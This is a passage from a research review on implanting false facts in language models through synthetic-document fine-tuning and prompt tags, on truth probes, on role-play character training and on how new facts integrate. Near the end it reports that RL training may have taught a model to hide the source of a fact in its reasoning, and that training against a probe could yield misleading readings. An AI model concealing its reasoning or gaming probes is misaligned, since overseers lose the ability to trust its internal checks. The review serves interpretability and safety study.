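Slocum and colleagues fitted a truth probe on ordinary true and false statements, then applied it to the implanted facts. They counted a success only if the probe classified the false statement as true and the original fact as false. Both SDF and prompting passed this test for most facts outside the egregious group. The probe therefore gave similar results for beliefs that survived an argument and beliefs that did not.

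A stricter test used Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers implanted 20 false facts and 20 true ones, and added 20 topics they had not trained the model on. For each of the 60 topics, they fitted a probe on true and false statements about the other 59 and tested it on the one left out. This method had a good chance of finding any single direction that separated implanted falsehoods from truths across topics.

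The probe detected most of the false facts, but it missed all of those about events after the end of the training data and three of the five about earlier events. The model had never seen the truth about the later events, so it had no knowledge that contradicted the false version. The three missed facts about earlier events are better evidence that training replaced existing knowledge, but a probe that has to work across 59 other topics could still miss a marker of falsehood specific to one fact.

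A probe may detect an implanted fact even when the model believes it. When Slocum and colleagues examined one of these probes with a sparse autoencoder, they found features that responded to hypothetical scenarios and to how normal a text seemed. The invented documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do, so the probe may have partly detected their style.

### Thirty characters and their beliefs

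Role-playing is a useful contrast because the model asserts false statements without being fine-tuned on documents that present them as true. In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B to play characters such as Charles Darwin and Marie Curie. They fine-tuned a low-rank adapter for each character on 300 questions with answers in character. The main results cover 15 historical characters, and a further check covered all 30, including some fictional or contemporary ones.

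The central test used statements now known to be false that the character would have believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves" for Darwin. The comparison set was false statements on similar topics that the character would have rejected. The fine-tuned models identified themselves as the character 98.4% of the time, so the role-play worked.

Sturgeon and colleagues used the crossed design described earlier to test whether training had moved the truth direction. At layer 30, the probes fitted to the 30 fine-tuned models had a cosine similarity of about 0.97 to the original probe and classified ordinary true and false statements about as well. The direction moved more at layer 56, where the similarity averaged 0.82 for the 15 historical characters.

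The agreement at layer 30 is limited evidence because the researchers fitted these probes on plain text. When they tested the original probe on ordinary true and false statements in a chat format, it was no better than chance at layers 24 to 30 but reached an AUROC of 0.92 at layer 56. The figure of 0.97 means that the direction in plain text hardly moved, but a probe at layer 30 may not detect truth in a conversation at all. The results from layer 56 are therefore more informative.

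The researchers put the scores on a scale where 0 is the average for ordinary false statements and 1 is the average for true ones. After fine-tuning, false statements that the character would have believed averaged 0.43, compared with 0.86 for statements that were true both then and now. Fine-tuning had raised the average for these false statements by only 0.05, so if both figures use the same scale, it was already about 0.38 beforehand. The probe may give intermediate scores to claims that merely sound plausible.

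Another probe distinguished, with 95.2% accuracy, false statements a character would have accepted from false statements the character would have rejected. Its direction was nearly orthogonal to the truth direction (cosine similarity −0.003). A model with both kinds of information could play Darwin accurately without changing which statements it represents as true.

The behavioural tests also suggest that the change is shallow. The researchers put a statement into the model's previous answer and replied, "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." They also asked questions whose answers depended on the statement. The table compares ordinary character fine-tuning with two other kinds of training.

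| Training of Llama 3.3 | Shift towards true | Defends the statement | Reasons from the statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on answers in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Open Character Training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Narrow training that caused emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Open Character Training uses DPO to favour answers that fit a short description of the character's voice and worldview, then supervised fine-tuning on the character's reflections about itself. Afterwards, the model also denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often. The third row comes from a model trained on bad medical advice and uses different statements, so its percentages aren't directly comparable. That model's largest shifts were for denials of historical atrocities and praise for the people responsible.

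The model fine-tuned on answers in character defended true statements from the character's era 65% of the time, so it was not simply giving in to every challenge. It often withdrew the false statements while still speaking as the character.

Several differences could explain why the false statements were less stable in these models than in SDF models. Slocum and colleagues trained on 40,000 documents about a single fact, whereas each character had only 300 examples covering many subjects. These examples also began with a prompt that identified the speaker, so the model could learn to give suitable answers without changing its general knowledge. The document format seems less important, because training on invented conversations worked about as well, provided the loss covered the user's messages as well as the assistant's.

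### How new information joins what a model knows

A model can learn a sentence without being able to use the fact elsewhere. Slocum and colleagues tested this by keeping the number of training documents at 40,000 and varying how many different prompts had produced them. Paraphrases of a single description worked about as well as varied documents when the questions were direct, but the varied documents did much better when the model had to apply the fact to a related problem. The paraphrases had raised the probability of the expected answer without connecting the fact to much else.

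The order of training also matters. In *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models* (2026), Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues invented 10,000 people and wrote a six-sentence biography of each, with the sentences always in the same order. They also wrote six questions and answers about each person, but used them in training for only 5,000 people. They trained Llama 3.2 with 3 billion weights either on all the biographies first and then the questions (two-stage training) or on both together (mixed training). They then tested it on the questions about the other 5,000 people, for whom it had seen only biographies.

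| Fact, in the order of the biography | Two-stage training | Mixed training |
|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 78.9% | 89.0% |
| Birth city | 47.8% | 89.4% |
| University | 21.7% | 79.4% |
| Job | 19.1% | 74.5% |
| Employer | 16.4% | 64.8% |
| Blood type | 31.3% | 51.3% |
| All six | 35.9% | 74.7% |

Both models could still complete about 97% of the biographies' facts, so the two-stage model had not forgotten them. It could give a person's job when shown the first half of their biography but often failed when a question gave only their name. In the biographies, the job always followed the birth date, birth city and university, so the model could learn to predict it from all of that text together. Blood type probably breaks the downward trend because there are few possible answers.

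The amount of training does not seem to explain the difference. Two-stage training used fewer weight updates than mixed training, but larger batches for the questions. Multiplying updates by batch size gives about 321,000 examples for two-stage training and 338,000 for mixed training, counting repeats.

To look for an internal cause, Zhang and colleagues fitted separate probes to predict a person's job from the model's activations on biographies and on questions, then tested each probe on the other format. In the two-stage model, the probe fitted on questions did much worse on activations from the full biographies. The gap was smaller after mixed training. They conclude that mixed training encourages representations that don't depend on format.

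The mismatch came mainly from the length of the text or the position of the fact within it, as the researchers point out, so "format" is too broad a description. When the probes read a single sentence about the person's job instead of the whole biography, the gap was below 10 percentage points in both models. A short statement and a question therefore produced similar activations even after two-stage training. The paper has not been peer reviewed, and the swapped-probe results correlate with recall but do not show what causes it.

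Mixing formats helps when each task leads the model to connect the new information with what it has already learned, but some tasks do not. Park (2026), in *Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks*, trained small transformers from scratch on questions about 5,075 real cities. The training data left out the cities' coordinates and included only code names and the answers to seven kinds of geometric question, such as the distance between two cities or the angle formed by three. A map of the world was clearly visible in the activations of a model trained on all seven tasks.

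Park then invented 100 cities in the Atlantic, together called Atlantis, and fine-tuned the model on 100,000 examples of one task that included them. The training data also contained earlier examples, to prevent forgetting, and a few examples of the other tasks. If the model placed the new cities on its existing map, it should have been able to use them in all seven tasks.

Training on angles helped the model use the Atlantis cities in every task. After training on distances, however, it could use them only for distances, even though distances to known cities contain enough information to locate a new one. Distance training thus let the model give correct distances without adding the cities to the map in a form the model could use for other tasks.

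Park found that learning Atlantis through one task tended to help more with another if the two tasks had produced similar activations in separate models, each trained from scratch on one task. The distance task had produced particularly unusual activations. When Park fine-tuned on several tasks together, including such a "divergent" task could hinder the integration of the new cities. Variety therefore helps only if the tasks lead the network to treat the new information in compatible ways. These networks are much simpler than language models, where nobody can list the tasks or check the right map in advance.

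### One belief behind different answers?

Slocum and colleagues' gravity model used the inverse cube law in one test and rejected it in another. It might have had two unconnected habits, or both answers might have depended on one weak belief, with a higher standard applied when the model was asked to find a mistake. Smolin and Wilder's method, which infers a single degree of belief from many kinds of answer, offers a way to distinguish these explanations.

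In their statistical model, z is the hidden degree of belief, between 0 and 1. For a yes-or-no decision j, the probability of a yes is

$$\operatorname{logit}\Pr(a_j=1\mid z)=\alpha_j+\beta_j\operatorname{logit}(z),\qquad \operatorname{logit}(z)=\log\frac{z}{1-z}$$

Each question has its own α_j and β_j, which are the same for all cases. Together they determine how strong the belief must be for yes to be the more likely answer, and β_j determines how sharply the answers change around that point.

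A model can give an event a 60% chance, refuse a bet that would be worth taking at any probability above 33%, and still be coherent. For example, if α is −5 and β is 5, the model accepts the bet about 5% of the time when z is 0.6 and 87% of the time when z is 0.8. It refuses bets it should accept, but its bets and its stated probabilities still depend on the same number. In an incoherent model, the stated probability would not help to predict the bets.

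For the most capable language models, one hidden number per case explained roughly 60% to 90% of the variation in the answers. Predictions usually remained good for a framing of the decision, or a subject area, that was left out when the statistical model was fitted. Adding a second hidden number did not detectably improve the results. For weaker language models, predictions were clearly worse for framings left out of the fitting than for those included. So for capable models, different questions can measure one shared variable, at least in the sense that this variable predicts the answers.

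No comparable analysis exists for implanted facts. It would have to test whether one number per fact predicts the results for the oven code, the budget estimates, the debates and the search for mistakes. Prior plausibility predicts the results of most of Slocum and colleagues' tests, which is a weak sign that the tests have something in common. But that could be because the tests are all harder for implausible facts, not because they draw on a shared belief.

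Sturgeon and colleagues compared an internal measure with behaviour. Within each character, a statement's truth score correlated with whether the model defended it, at 0.21 on average. Models defended about 7% of statements that scored one standard deviation below the average and 27% of those that scored one standard deviation above it. The correlation should be stronger if the probe and the challenge both measured the same variable well. However, the researchers tried each challenge only once, and the randomness in a single yes-or-no result lowers the correlation.

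### From a truth probe to a belief

Prompting is the clearest example of why a positive reading from a truth probe isn't enough to show belief. It changed the probe's classification of most facts, yet the models often abandoned those facts when challenged. A standing belief has to persist outside the conversation that introduced it, but these activations may have represented what was true in the conversation so far, which a counterargument then changed.

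Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, combined prompting with SDF. They fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Qwen 3 on documents about false facts, each preceded by a tag stating its fact. They wanted the model to treat any statement in the tag as its own knowledge, including statements it had never seen in training. On simple questions, the model acted on new false facts without mentioning the tag 65% of the time after training on 100 facts and 86% after training on 10,000, compared with 9% for the original model.

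They then checked the activations with a Jacobian lens, a refinement of the logit lens that estimates how an activation in a middle layer will affect the final output. They measured how strongly words such as "false" and "incorrect" appeared. In the original model, these words were prominent when the tag contained a false statement. In an SDF model, they appeared for false facts in general but not for the one it had learned. In the new model, they hardly appeared when the tag contained a false fact, much as in an SDF model with its own implanted fact.

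The internal readings were similar, but the new model abandoned its beliefs more often when users pushed back. Sutradhar and Roger also chose their training settings so that, without the tag, the model would believe the false facts no more than the original did. Fine-tuning had taught it a general rule for using the tag, and the particular fact was lost when the prompt was removed. A reading taken while the tag is present can't show whether the model is following that rule or has the fact stored in its weights.

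SDF has a different side effect, which Sutradhar and Roger found by asking models whether various people, places and things were real or fictional. Models trained by SDF on a single false fact became worse at telling the two apart, while the model with the tag kept most of this ability. An implanted fact might therefore look true partly because training has made the model more willing to accept invented things. This is probably not the full explanation, because the lens results showed signs that the SDF models still rejected false facts they had not learned.

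Training can also make tests of belief less reliable. In a further experiment, Sutradhar and Roger used reinforcement learning to reward the model for acting on the fact without mentioning the tag, even in its written reasoning. Its belief scores rose, but they acknowledge that it may only have learned to hide where the fact came from. A developer who trained against a truth probe would face the same problem, because the activations could change in any way that produced the desired probe reading.

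The evidence would be stronger if changing the supposed belief inside the model also changed the answers that should depend on it. For the cake model, researchers could shift the activation for the baking temperature back towards 350°F and check whether the oven code, safety advice and budget estimate all changed to match, while answers about other subjects stayed the same. If only the direct answer about temperature changed, the probe would have found information used for that answer, not a belief that the others depend on.
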